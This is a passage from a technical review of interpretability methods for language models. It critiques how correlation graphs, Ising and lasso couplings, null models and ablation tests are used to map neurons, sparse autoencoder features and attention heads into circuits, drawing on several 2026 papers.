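Finer experiments within a group don't settle the matter either. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) builds communities of neurons from attributions that occur together, which are closer to causal effects than activations are. It then keeps each subset of a community in turn (512 subsets for a community of nine neurons) and measures how far the model's predictions shift. In the community that handles "there is" and "there are", the analysis singles out one neuron in layer 19.

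Such a search can identify the essential members of a group, but different wirings can give the same results. If A acts only through B, removing A, B or both does the same damage. This is also true if A and B are independent and a later unit requires input from both.

### Uses that do not need correct edges

Hidden common inputs may not matter for some purposes. A correlation matrix summarises a model's activity, and a probe can learn from it even if none of the units in it influence each other. Zheng and colleagues used their graphs to distinguish true from false answers to questions, with accuracy up to 9.73% better than methods based on activations. They could also recognise a small model by its graphs after 16,000 more training steps had changed its weights. Common inputs can help with such tasks because the graph's information about the text may be what makes it useful.

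Steering also requires little of the map. Even if every edge in the China cluster is spurious, the edges still group the right features to change. Deng and colleagues needed only a handful of prompts to find this group. Another practical use is removing units of low degree. Zheng and colleagues removed 10% of the units in one layer of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its accuracy on MMLU fell by only 2.86%.

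False edges cause errors when someone uses the map to predict how changing one unit will affect the others, or to explain how the model gets from the question to the answer. Predictions can also fail on new text if the common driver behaves differently than it did in the training text. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) sensibly addresses this by drawing two graphs. One records which features occur together across a body of text, and the other uses transcoders to trace mechanisms between layers. Readers can use the first to see how topics are related without mistaking it for a circuit.

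### Null models

Even a claim about groups of units needs a comparison, because removing almost any large group does some damage. A null model provides that comparison by showing what the same analysis would find if the claimed structure were absent.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to clusters of neurons in vision networks. They built some clusters from activation correlations and others from the weights alone. They removed each cluster's neurons and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. If a cluster had no special importance, removing it would reduce accuracy more than removing any of the random groups only one time in twenty.

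Unusually important clusters turned up more often than expected by chance. But the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group, and removing it did not affect particular classes more selectively than removing a random group did. Hod and colleagues also found no clear difference between clusters from correlations and clusters from weights, so using activation data introduced the problem of common inputs with no consistent advantage over a method that needs no data.

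Claims about the shape of a whole graph need a null model too. Network scientists call a graph "small-world" if it has tight local clusters but short paths between distant nodes. *A Path Already Walked* gives the usual measure as

$$\sigma = \frac{C / C_{\text{rand}}}{L / L_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $C$ measures how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other, $L$ is the average length of the shortest paths, and the subscript marks the averages over random graphs. Everything depends on how someone generates those random graphs. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) draws graphs of attention heads from their activations and tests whether small-world structure goes with better reasoning, so the choice has practical consequences.

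The position paper proposes that anyone presenting such a graph should state its nodes, edge rule and prompts, the null model, and the behaviour the graph is meant to predict. The null model should preserve the architecture, the number of edges, each node's degree and the order of the layers. The paper also recommends reporting how results change with the threshold, and it states in advance what would count against each claim. For example, a graph fails the small-world test if $\sigma$ is no higher than in the null graphs and its hubs predict nothing beyond what simpler measures of single units predict.

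These are good rules, but for correlation graphs the proposed null is too weak. Correlations tend to form triangles by themselves. If A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must correlate at

$$r_{AC} \geq 0.9 \cdot 0.9 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.9^2)(1 - 0.9^2)} = 0.62$$

or more. In a graph with a threshold of 0.6, every such triple therefore becomes a triangle. Shuffling the edges while preserving degrees destroys these triangles, so a correlation graph can look highly clustered by comparison even if a common input produced every edge.

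A stronger null would shuffle each unit's activations separately before computing the correlations, replacing its activation on a token with its activation on the same token at a similar position in another text. This keeps the correlations that come from token identity and position and removes most of the others. If the graph hardly changes, token identity and position explain it. Edges that disappear would need another explanation, which could still be a common input from the wider context.

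*A Path Already Walked* reports no experiments, so it doesn't show which claims about transformer graphs would hold up when tested. It suggests starting with two or three families of models, building one graph from interventions and another from activation correlations over the same components and prompts, and testing both against null models.

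## Regression and Ising models fitted to network features

Several groups have fitted regressions and Ising models to the features of language models. These methods can correct for common causes that were recorded. Most groups worked within a single layer, where features cannot influence one another for a given text. A link between two such features can be "direct" only in the statistical sense that the other recorded features do not account for it.

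### Couplings that group features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) used an Ising model to find sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that together represent one concept. Many concepts have a range of values, such as temperatures or days of the week, and language models often arrange these values along a curve or surface, called a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a circle. An SAE usually spreads such a shape over many features, each responding to part of it, so a single feature reveals little about the whole concept.

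Bhalla and colleagues point out that using co-activation to find such a group mixes two kinds of association. Two features may be active together because they represent the same manifold, or because their concepts tend to appear in the same texts. Features that are active almost everywhere also co-occur with every other feature. The researchers therefore reduced each feature to active or inactive and fitted an Ising model with penalised regressions like those used for neurons. The model's biases account for how often each feature is active, and its couplings should show the dependence that remains between two features given all the others.

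The sign of a coupling depends on how the SAE divides the manifold. If a few features together represent the whole manifold, they are active at the same time and have positive couplings. If each feature covers its own region, such as a single weekday, only one is active at a time and the couplings are negative. Trained SAEs mostly fell in between, with many overlapping features.

Negative couplings are hard to estimate for sparse features. In an SAE with 32,768 features, of which an average of 64 are active per token, a typical feature is active on one token in 512. Two such features that are never active together have a correlation of only −0.002. A coupling can be much more strongly negative, but detecting the exclusion takes a lot of text. In a million tokens, two independent features would be active together only about four times on average, and about 2% of independent pairs would never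 be active together. The SAE has 537 million pairs, so roughly 12 million could look mutually exclusive by chance.

### What holding other features fixed removes

A linear example shows why such a model can help find groups. Suppose that two concepts, X and Y, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 in the text. Two features measure X and two measure Y, each with independent noise of variance 1. Each partial correlation between two features holds the other two fixed.

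| Pair of features | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Different concepts | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Links within a concept were twice as strong as links between concepts, and are now five times as strong. X's second feature already contains much of the information Y could provide about X's first feature, so little dependence remains between the two concepts.

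None of these four features influences another. The strong links that remain within a concept come from a hidden common input, X or Y. Such links would be errors in a map of neurons, but Bhalla and colleagues want to find them, because features with the same hidden cause are the ones that represent the same concept. These couplings would be poor evidence for the edges of a circuit.

Links between concepts also weaken without disappearing. Bhalla and colleagues mention that a latent variable such as the topic of a text can make two features correlate, but their Ising model has no latent variables. Suppose a topic covers 10% of all tokens, and two features are each active on 20% of tokens within it and 1% outside it, independently in both cases. An Ising model of these two features alone gives a coupling of 1.83 (with activity written as 0 or 1), so the odds that one is active are about six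 times as high when the other is active. Adding a third feature that tracked the topic perfectly would reduce the coupling to zero. Without such a feature, the correction depends on how well the other features predict the topic.

### A test without chance co-occurrence

To test the method, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was a sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on two million such sums, fitted the Ising model and grouped the features by the absolute size of their couplings. The groups matched the true manifolds well when the autoencoder kept about 8 to 16 features active per data point, and were less distinct with fewer or more.

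However, the test chose manifolds at random, so the Ising model did not have to separate shared structure from concepts' tendency to appear together. When 4 of 48 manifolds are present at random, the correlation between the presence of any two is only −1/47, or about −0.02. The test shows that couplings can recover groups in this easier setting. A harder test would make some manifolds appear together often and check whether their features still fell into separate groups.

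The autoencoder also creates dependence of its own. These were Top-K autoencoders, which keep a fixed number $k$ of features active. With activity written as 0 or 1, this means that

$$x_i = k - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j,$$

so the other features determine each one exactly. A logistic regression could predict every feature perfectly by giving all pairs the same large negative coupling, whatever the features represent. The penalty prevents this extreme, and the clear groups suggest that the method coped. But Bhalla and colleagues justify it with a theorem that a zero coupling means independence given all other features. The theorem requires every pattern of activity to have a nonzero probability, whereas a Top-K autoencoder rules out almost all patterns.

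### Five measures on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures on Llama 3.1 8B. They used labelled prompts to choose three features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). A good measure should separate the 9 pairs within a concept from the 27 pairs across concepts.

Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active when another is, gave the clearest groups. Pearson correlation and decoder direction similarity did not show these groups. The fifth measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features are active together with how often they would be if they were independent.

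Despite its name, conditional co-activation doesn't hold any third feature fixed, yet it worked about as well as the Ising model. The comparison also relies on how clear the groups look in matrices of nine features. It therefore gives little evidence that correcting for other features improves the map, even for finding groups.

The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied without labels to an SAE for layer 19, along with an unexpected group for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. This SAE fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number for each token, so the constraint on the couplings is weaker. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the approach as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) fits the same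 kind of model to attention heads, some of which can influence others because they are in different layers.

### One regression for each feature

An Ising model discards how strongly each feature is active. A lasso regression keeps this information. For each feature $i$, it chooses the weights $b_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \Big(z_i(t) - \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}\, z_j(t)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} |b_{ij}|,$$

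where $z_i(t)$ is the feature's activation on token $t$. The first sum is the prediction error, and the penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, $b_{ij}$ would equal $-K_{ij}/K_{ii}$, so this is another way to look for zeros in the precision matrix.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applies this method to SAEs for Google's Gemma models, using general web text and biology texts. The resulting graphs are sparse and stable across samples, and they often link features with related meanings. Neither raw correlations nor the similarity of decoder directions explains the graphs well. This suggests that holding other features fixed changes the map, but it doesn't show that the new map is closer to a circuit.

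A preliminary trial of the same kind of method on Gemma 2 27B used a layer 10 SAE with about 131,000 features, of which about 134 were active on an average token. To save computation, it first tested which features were correlated and kept only the strongest candidates for each regression. It then kept an edge only if each of its two features helped to predict the other. The trial repeated this on 30 random samples of text. Each time, it also analysed a control copy with every feature's activations shuffled separately, which destroys any dependence between features.

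| Samples in which an edge appeared | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Nearly all the edges that appeared only once could be due to chance. Requiring two appearances left 57,047 edges, about one for every 150,000 pairs, with an estimated false discovery rate of 3.5%. The 302 edges that appeared every time joined 227 features. Some of the small clusters were easy to interpret, such as one for possessive pronouns and another for forms of "to be". Many of the smallest contained near-duplicates.

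The 3.5% is an estimate of the share of edges that reflect no real dependence, not the share that are causally wrong. All 57,047 edges join features in the same layer, so it would be a mistake to read any of them as influence. Shuffling can't detect this error because it removes the dependence created by common inputs along with all other dependence. A topic that drives two features will do so in almost every sample of similar text, so the edge between them may well be among the most stable.

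The researcher who ran the trial gives similar warnings. Stability under resampling doesn't show that the features are faithful to the model, and the graph is not a true precision graph because SAE activations don't follow a normal distribution. The graph also depends on the initial screening by correlation. Screening would discard the pair in the earlier example, where a direct influence and a common input cancel, because their correlation is 0 even though their partial correlation is 0.71.

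Controlling for other features can also create false links, because a third feature can respond to the hidden causes of both features in a pair. For example, one feature might respond to mentions of Texas, another to questions about capitals, and a third to either. Holding the third fixed can then create a negative link between the first two through the collider effect. The Ising model can produce false links in the same way.

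### Arrows within one layer

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, go further and learn a direction for each edge. They averaged the activations in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium over the tokens of each prompt and trained an SAE with 256 features on the averages. They did this separately for three sets of reasoning questions, with 300 questions from each. For the 64 most frequently active features, they then looked for a matrix $W$ that minimises

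$$\lVert C - CW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert W \rVert_1 + \lambda_2\big[\mathrm{tr}(e^{W \circ W}) - 64\big].$$

$C$ has a row for each prompt and a column for each feature, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight with which feature $i$ predicts feature $j$. $W \circ W$ is $W$ with each weight squared. The last term adds up all paths from a feature back to itself, so it is zero only if the arrows form no loops. The fitted graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows.

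All of these features are in one layer, so the direction of an arrow must come from the data, and least squares chooses it for a poor reason. Take two features with variances $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ and correlation $r$, measured from their averages. The prediction errors for the two directions are

$$A \to B:\; s_A^2 + s_B^2(1 - r^2), \qquad B \to A:\; s_B^2 + s_A^2(1 - r^2).$$

The first minus the second is $r^2(s_A^2 - s_B^2)$. If we ignore the penalties, the arrow points to whichever feature varies more. Multiplying one feature's activations by ten and dividing its decoder direction by ten would leave the SAE's output unchanged but could reverse the arrow. *Nonnegative DAG Learning via Concomitant Estimation* (2026) states more generally that least-squares methods of this kind implicitly assume equal noise variances, and that unequal variances bias the graph.

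The model also has no constant term, so independent features can appear linked unless the activations are centred first. For example, if two features are each active on half of the prompts with strength 1, independently of each other, the best weight for predicting one from the other is 0.5.

### Ablating a fitted model

Meherab and colleagues present their main result as a test by intervention. For each feature $i$, they take the set $D_i$ of features to which it has a weight above 0.01, set $c_i$ to zero and calculate

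$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{j \in D_i} \big\lVert [CW]_j^{\,c_i = 0} - [CW]_j \big\rVert_1.$$

But $CW$ is the prediction of the fitted linear model. Setting $c_i$ to zero changes the prediction for feature $j$ by exactly $-c_i W_{ij}$ on each prompt, so the formula reduces to

$$\Delta_i = \Big(\text{average of } W_{ij} \text{ over } D_i\Big) \times \Big(\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over all prompts}\Big).$$

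Both factors are known once the model is fitted. The calculation doesn't change any activations in GPT-2, so it can't show whether an arrow matches an influence within GPT-2.

In the earlier fork, C drives both A and B, and a regression of B on A has a slope of 0.5. If A is 2, setting it to zero in the fitted equation lowers the prediction for B by 1, but setting it to zero in the network leaves B unchanged. The fitted equation would give the same result if A actually influenced B with that slope.

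The overall score averages 20 ratios, each comparing the $\Delta$ of features that have many outgoing arrows with that of randomly chosen features. Each ratio is capped at 10, and its denominator has a floor of 0.001. Choosing features from the graph scored 5.65 on average. Choosing them by how much they varied scored 3.38, by activation strength 2.48, and at random 1.03.

Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap because random features often have no outgoing arrows, and they call the score a lower bound. But the cap alone could produce a score of this size. If 52% of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the rest had the same effect as the chosen ones, the score would be $0.52 \times 10 + 0.48 \times 1 = 5.68$. Under the same assumptions, comparing random features with each other would give about 2.7, so the reported random baseline of 1.03, identical for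 all three sets of questions, is hard to interpret.

They also report that a random graph scores near chance, but the learned graph may score higher simply because its arrows start from fewer features. Placing 226 arrows at random among 64 features would leave only about 3% of the features without an outgoing arrow, so few ratios would reach the cap. They also fit and evaluate the graph on the same prompts, and use the graph's own weights to score its choice of features.

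Ablating the features in GPT-2 would still not test these arrows. Removing feature $i$ means subtracting its activation $c_i$ times its decoder direction $d_i$ from the layer's activations. If the SAE is then applied to the result, the input to feature $j$ changes by $-c_i\, (w_j \cdot d_i)$, where $w_j$ is feature $j$'s encoder direction. For a given $c_i$, this change depends only on how the SAE's directions overlap, not on any computation in GPT-2. An ablation could show whether feature $i$ influences features in later layers or the model's answer, but the graph doesn't represent those effects.

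### Regressions that follow the order of the layers

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of direction by predicting each unit only from units that the model computes earlier. They cite evidence that methods that learn directions from data can do well in simulations just by exploiting differences in variance. Fixing the order in advance rules out this shortcut. It also keeps effects of the target out of the controls, which removes the simplest collider effect. But the controls can still include units on the path from source to target, and holding those fixed is risky if they share a hidden input with the target.

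They tested this method, CircuitLasso, on small transformers built to contain known circuits. They compared it with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each edge affects the output, and with a more accurate version that uses integrated gradients. The table gives averages over the 16 artificial tasks and includes a map with no edges as a baseline.

| Method | True edges missed | False edges | Total errors |
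|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 2.35 |
| Attribution patching | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.08 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 1.65 | 0.54 | 2.19 |
| No edges at all | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 |

The regression nearly matched the better gradient method without using gradients. It took about 16 seconds per network instead of 49, in timings that include one further task. About three quarters of the edges it reported were correct, but it found only 43% of the true edges. The circuits were so small that a map with no edges would have been at least as accurate in 5 of the 16 cases.

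This is the best evidence so far that a regression on activations can recover real edges in an artificial network. It doesn't show how much the controls contributed, because Yin and colleagues did not include plain correlation in the comparison. Correlation might have done fairly well, since *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports that correlations between features in different layers of GPT-2 Small often, but not always, correspond to causal relationships. The regression also used both normal prompts and deliberately altered ones, which may have separated units that usually vary together.

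Yin and colleagues then applied the method to SAE features in GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences from a test of grammatical acceptability. One of their graphs has an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They call this edge spurious and attribute it to the two concepts occurring in the same sentences. Other edges link "-self" features from layer 8 through layer 12, possibly because the residual stream carries the same signal forward.

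The model computes layer 12 from layer 11, so a complete recording of layer 11 would leave no hidden inputs to layer 12. The features are an incomplete recording because they omit the SAE's reconstruction error, and because averaging them over each sentence loses which word each feature responded to. Each layer also has 32,768 features, nearly four for every sentence, so many combinations of weights fit equally well and the penalty determines which one the regression returns.

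Yin and colleagues acknowledge the missing inputs and warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. They still consider the map conservative because the penalty removes weak links, whether these come from omitted causes or from real but small influences. But a strong hidden input can create a false edge that survives the penalty. To test the edge from hunger to "-self" directly, one could suppress the hunger feature in layer 11 and measure the "-self" feature in layer 12.

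## Whether correlation predicts the effect of ablation

Grouping units by their correlations takes far less work than ablating them, so it would be useful to know how often the two methods agree. Xu compares them directly in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, which groups attention heads by their Ising couplings and then removes one group per test. A strongly coupled group may consist of heads that do a job together, heads that merely respond to the same input, or heads whose output makes the model's predictions worse. The couplings could look alike in all three cases, but the effects of removing the group should differ.

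### From attention patterns to a group of heads

Xu ran three language models (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B) on 2,000 passages of 256 tokens each. Some batches were natural text, and others were synthetic sequences that a model can continue by copying an earlier pattern.

For every head and passage, Xu recorded the largest attention weight the head gave to any one token when the model made its prediction. A high value means the head is focusing on a single token, whichever it is. Xu split each head's values at their median, so every head counts as active in half of the passages. Xu then computed the couplings with logistic regressions, following the method of Bhalla and colleagues, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into 4 to 12 groups.

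The groups depended partly on the couplings and partly on earlier labels. Xu had already labelled many heads by what they attend to, such as the first token, the previous token or the current token itself. Xu used these labels to set the number of clusters, and chose which cluster to test based on the labels, the cluster's size and the strength of its internal couplings.

Xu then set the output of every head in the chosen group to zero and did the same for five random sets of the same size. For each measure, the result is a z-score:

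$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{group}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{random}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that the ablation causes, and the bar and $s$ stand for the mean and standard deviation over the five random sets. The measures were accuracy, loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) and the target logit. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

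### The five tests

| Model and text | Group removed | Change in loss | Same for random sets | Change in target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 heads in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 heads in 7 layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 heads in layers 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 heads in layers 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 |
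| OLMoE, natural | 22 heads in 8 layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 |

The clearest success is OLMo on natural text. Removing a group of 10 heads raised the loss by 1.44 and cut accuracy from 0.278 to 0.104, while removing any of the five random sets slightly lowered the loss. The z-score for loss is 36, partly because the five random sets happened to have very similar effects. Removing the group from OLMo's synthetic test did more damage in absolute terms, but its z-score is only 1.83.

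Removing that smaller group did as much damage as removing all 16 heads in layer 0, which raised the loss by 1.78. Xu infers that the other 11 heads contribute almost nothing or duplicate what the group does. Duplication seems more likely, since removing random sets of heads from the same layer raised the loss by 0.60 on average. The Pythia group from synthetic text was much more spread out. It contained 45% of the heads in its seven layers, and removing it did 72% as much damage as removing every head in those layers. Xu calls this result a weak pass.

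In both synthetic tests, the models could hardly do the task. OLMo predicted the right token in 20 of 2,000 passages before the ablation and in 5 after it. Its loss rose from 9.5 to 11.3, whereas guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. The ablation therefore mostly made a poor predictor worse than guessing, which is weak evidence that these heads carry out the copying.

### What five random sets can show

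With only five random sets as controls, even a group that does more damage than all of them has weak statistical support. The probability of such a result by chance is usually estimated as $(k+1)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of random sets and $k$ is the number that do at least as much damage as the group. With $B = 5$, this estimate can't be lower than 1/6. The z-scores help only if one assumes a distribution. If the effects of random sets are normally distributed, another random set would reach a z-score of 1.83 about 9% of the time when the mean and standard deviation are estimated from five sets, compared with 3% if they were known exactly.

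*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a stricter test on GPT-2 Small. Huang chose the five heads with the largest ablation effects on half of the prompts, measured their effects on the other half, and compared them with 1,000 random sets of heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers. Removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for heads from the same layers. No control set had as large an effect as the chosen heads. However, Huang couldn't establish that these heads mattered more for copying words than for arithmetic. The estimated probability of the difference arising by chance was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger run. Xu's tests include no second task, so they can't show that a group has a particular function.

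In the synthetic tests, Xu drew the random sets from the same layers as the group. For natural text, the protocol was to draw them from all heads outside the group, and the dense models' groups were in the first few layers. Every later layer can depend on those heads, so the natural-text tests may partly show that early heads matter more than average. The use of labels raises a similar doubt, because a head with a sharp, recognisable attention pattern may matter more than a typical head whether or not it is coupled to others. The fair control would be random sets of equally recognisable heads.

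Xu also used the same passages to find each group and to test it, and removed heads only by zeroing them, which can disturb a model more than replacing their outputs with typical values. Despite these limitations, the 17-point drop in OLMo's accuracy is too large to dismiss. The group matters, but it is less certain that it was found because of the couplings.

### When the logit and the loss disagree

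In Pythia on natural text, the target logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu reads this as redundancy: the group is important for predicting the right token, but later layers partly make up for its loss. There is a simpler explanation for most of the gap. For a token with logit $z_{\text{target}}$, the loss is $\log \sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{target}}$, where the sum runs over the vocabulary, so

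$$\Delta\text{loss} = \Delta \log \sum_v e^{z_v} - \Delta z_{\text{target}}.$$

In Pythia, the first term on the right must have fallen by 2.95 on average. The model's scores as a whole dropped by nearly as much as the score of the correct token. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the shared shift before measuring an ablation's effect. Much of the z-score of −52.5 for the target logit could therefore reflect a change that has no effect on the model's probabilities.

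The ablation did lower accuracy, from 0.279 to 0.211, a net loss of about 136 correct answers. Xu recommends the target logit as the main measure, but this example suggests that accuracy and loss are safer.

### The group that made predictions worse

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. On natural text, OLMoE's clusters of heads matched the labelled head types no better than chance. Xu suspected that how heads are active together depends on which experts are in use, and so divided the passages into four sets by routing and fitted a separate Ising model to each.

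In one set of 637 passages, the match rose to 0.191 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu compared this with ten random divisions of the passages, whose best matches averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. The real division scored about three standard deviations above that average. Yet removing a 22-head group derived from this set improved the loss by 0.65 on the same passages and by 1.25 on all the others. Removing random sets of heads improved it by only 0.08 and 0.20.

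These heads had unusually large effects, with z-scores of −5.6 and −12.9, so the group does influence the model. But neither the couplings nor the comparison with random divisions indicated that the model would predict better without the group. The null test is also weak evidence about this group, because only 2 of its 22 heads had a label.

The measures conflict, although Xu argues that no choice of measure could support calling the group a circuit. On the passages where Xu found the group, accuracy fell slightly and the target logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's own criteria, though the paper describes it as the wrong direction. The loss still improved because the scores of competing tokens fell further. On the other passages, the loss was very high before the ablation, at 7.65, and accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points. The model was probably giving confident wrong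 answers there, and removing the heads made it less confident. Xu's conclusion that these heads don't support good predictions on this text still seems right.

### A useful group without any true edges

The five heads in layer 0 of OLMo had the cleanest couplings in the study. All ten pairs were positively coupled, and their average coupling was 0.34, compared with 0.06 between these heads and the rest. At a coupling of 0.34, the odds that one head is focused are about 3.8 times as high when the other is focused, with all other heads held fixed.

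The heads share a layer, so none of these couplings can represent influence between them. Only the token vectors and position information precede layer 0, so any common cause must lie in the text. All five heads were labeled as attending to the current token, so that token's identity may be part of the common cause. A circuit map that connected these heads to each other would have ten spurious edges, but removing the group would still damage the model more than removing most other sets of heads from the same layer.

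Some pairs in the 10-head group from natural text can be tested for edges. Four of the heads are in layer 0 and six are in layer 1, so 21 of the 45 pairs share a layer and cannot be edges. For the other 24, a researcher could remove the layer 0 head and check whether the layer 1 head's attention changes. Xu measured only the model's final predictions.

### Simple association beat the Ising model

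Xu also tried grouping heads by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state of one unit reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike an Ising coupling, mutual information doesn't control for the other units. In the two dense models (those without experts), the mutual information clusters matched the labelled head types about twice as well as the Ising clusters.

This is close to a direct comparison of plain correlation with the corrected kind. Since every head is active in exactly half of the passages, the mutual information between two heads depends only on their correlation $r$:

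$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+r)\ln(1+r) + (1-r)\ln(1-r)\big].$$

Mutual information increases with $|r|$, so ranking pairs by mutual information gives the same order as ranking them by absolute correlation.

Xu suggests that the median split is responsible. The Ising model is useful partly because it corrects for units that are active almost everywhere, and after the split there are none. Explaining away may also have weakened the signal. By the earlier $1/n$ rule for a shared driver, 13 heads that correlate at 0.5 through one common cause have partial correlations of only about 0.08. With 2,000 passages and 128 heads, the standard error is about 0.02, so the link is still detectable but much less distinct. Heads of the same type probably share causes, so a method designed to remove the effects of common causes will also remove some of the evidence that they belong together.

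The result concerns labels and comes from a side comparison for which Xu gives no detailed figures. Xu did not ablate the groups that mutual information found, so nobody knows whether they have more effect on the models.

### Heads that look right

Labels are a doubtful standard because a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its importance. Xu showed this by repeating the ablations on versions of the models saved during training. After a billion training tokens, Pythia's previous-token heads already attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to random positions, yet removing them lowered the loss. After two billion tokens, the OLMo heads that would later specialise in the first token did not yet favour it at all, but removing them hurt accuracy far more than removing random heads. Xu describes this as function appearing before form. The heads already mattered at that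 stage, but they could have been doing something else.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. It ranked 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known cases of one gene regulating another. Replacing the attention of the ten best heads with uniform attention left the model's score on a test of gene perturbations practically unchanged at 0.703, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The difference is tiny, but it is the opposite of what the ranking would predict. The attention seems to have tracked which genes are active together, so maps based on it have the same problem of common inputs as the data.

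### What a discovery score cannot determine

These examples leave open whether a better statistic could have predicted the effects of the ablations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a limit on every statistic that uses only recorded activations and outputs. If an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which the recorded activations never vary, the data can't determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

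Correlations don't determine how changing an activation would affect the output, as an example with two activations and two prompts shows. Suppose the activations $(x_1, x_2)$ are (1, 0) on the first prompt and (2, 0) on the second, and the outputs are 1 and 2. The output could be $x_1 + t\,x_2$ for any number $t$, because $x_2$ is zero on both prompts. Adding 1 to $x_2$ would change the output by $t$, which could be 5 or −5. Correlations, partial correlations and Ising couplings computed from these prompts would be the same for every $t$. If the output is the input to a later feature, the same argument applies to an edge.

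The proof assumes we know nothing else about the model that would rule out some values of $t$. It is most relevant to small samples. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, at most 11 at a time, so the activations could vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. Nearly every steering direction lies almost entirely outside the space spanned by those directions. A large and varied body of text might leave no direction outside that space, which would remove this particular obstacle.

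Their main theorem concerns errors that can remain even then. It compares two predictions of what an intervention will do. One multiplies a regression slope by the average change in the feature. The other, which they call the attribution, uses the gradient of the output $F$:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the vector of activations and $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the intervention makes to it. The gap between the predictions splits exactly into three parts. The table has one example of each from Guo and colleagues, with the actual effect worked out in the last column.

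| Source of the gap | Example | Regression | Gradient | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response is curved | $F = x^3$, with $x$ either −1 or 1; add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Another unit moves in step | $F = x_2$, with $x_1 = x_2$ in all data; add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The size of the change varies with the model's sensitivity | $F = x^2/4$, with $x$ either 0 or 2; set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

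In the second row, two units always move together, which is when common inputs cause errors. In the third row, the regression correctly predicts the average effect of the ablation, while the gradient estimate is twice as large. The theorem measures how far a regression departs from a gradient estimate, and the third row shows that the gradient estimate can itself be wrong about a full ablation.

### How large the errors are in practice

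Guo and colleagues tested the two predictions on SAE features from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They first steered the features with the largest regression slopes, each by a small amount. The slopes were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects. The gradient was closer in all 380 cases, but the steps typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, and a gradient is almost bound to be accurate for steps that small. With steps of five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient was badly wrong for most features chosen by another method, FDFI.

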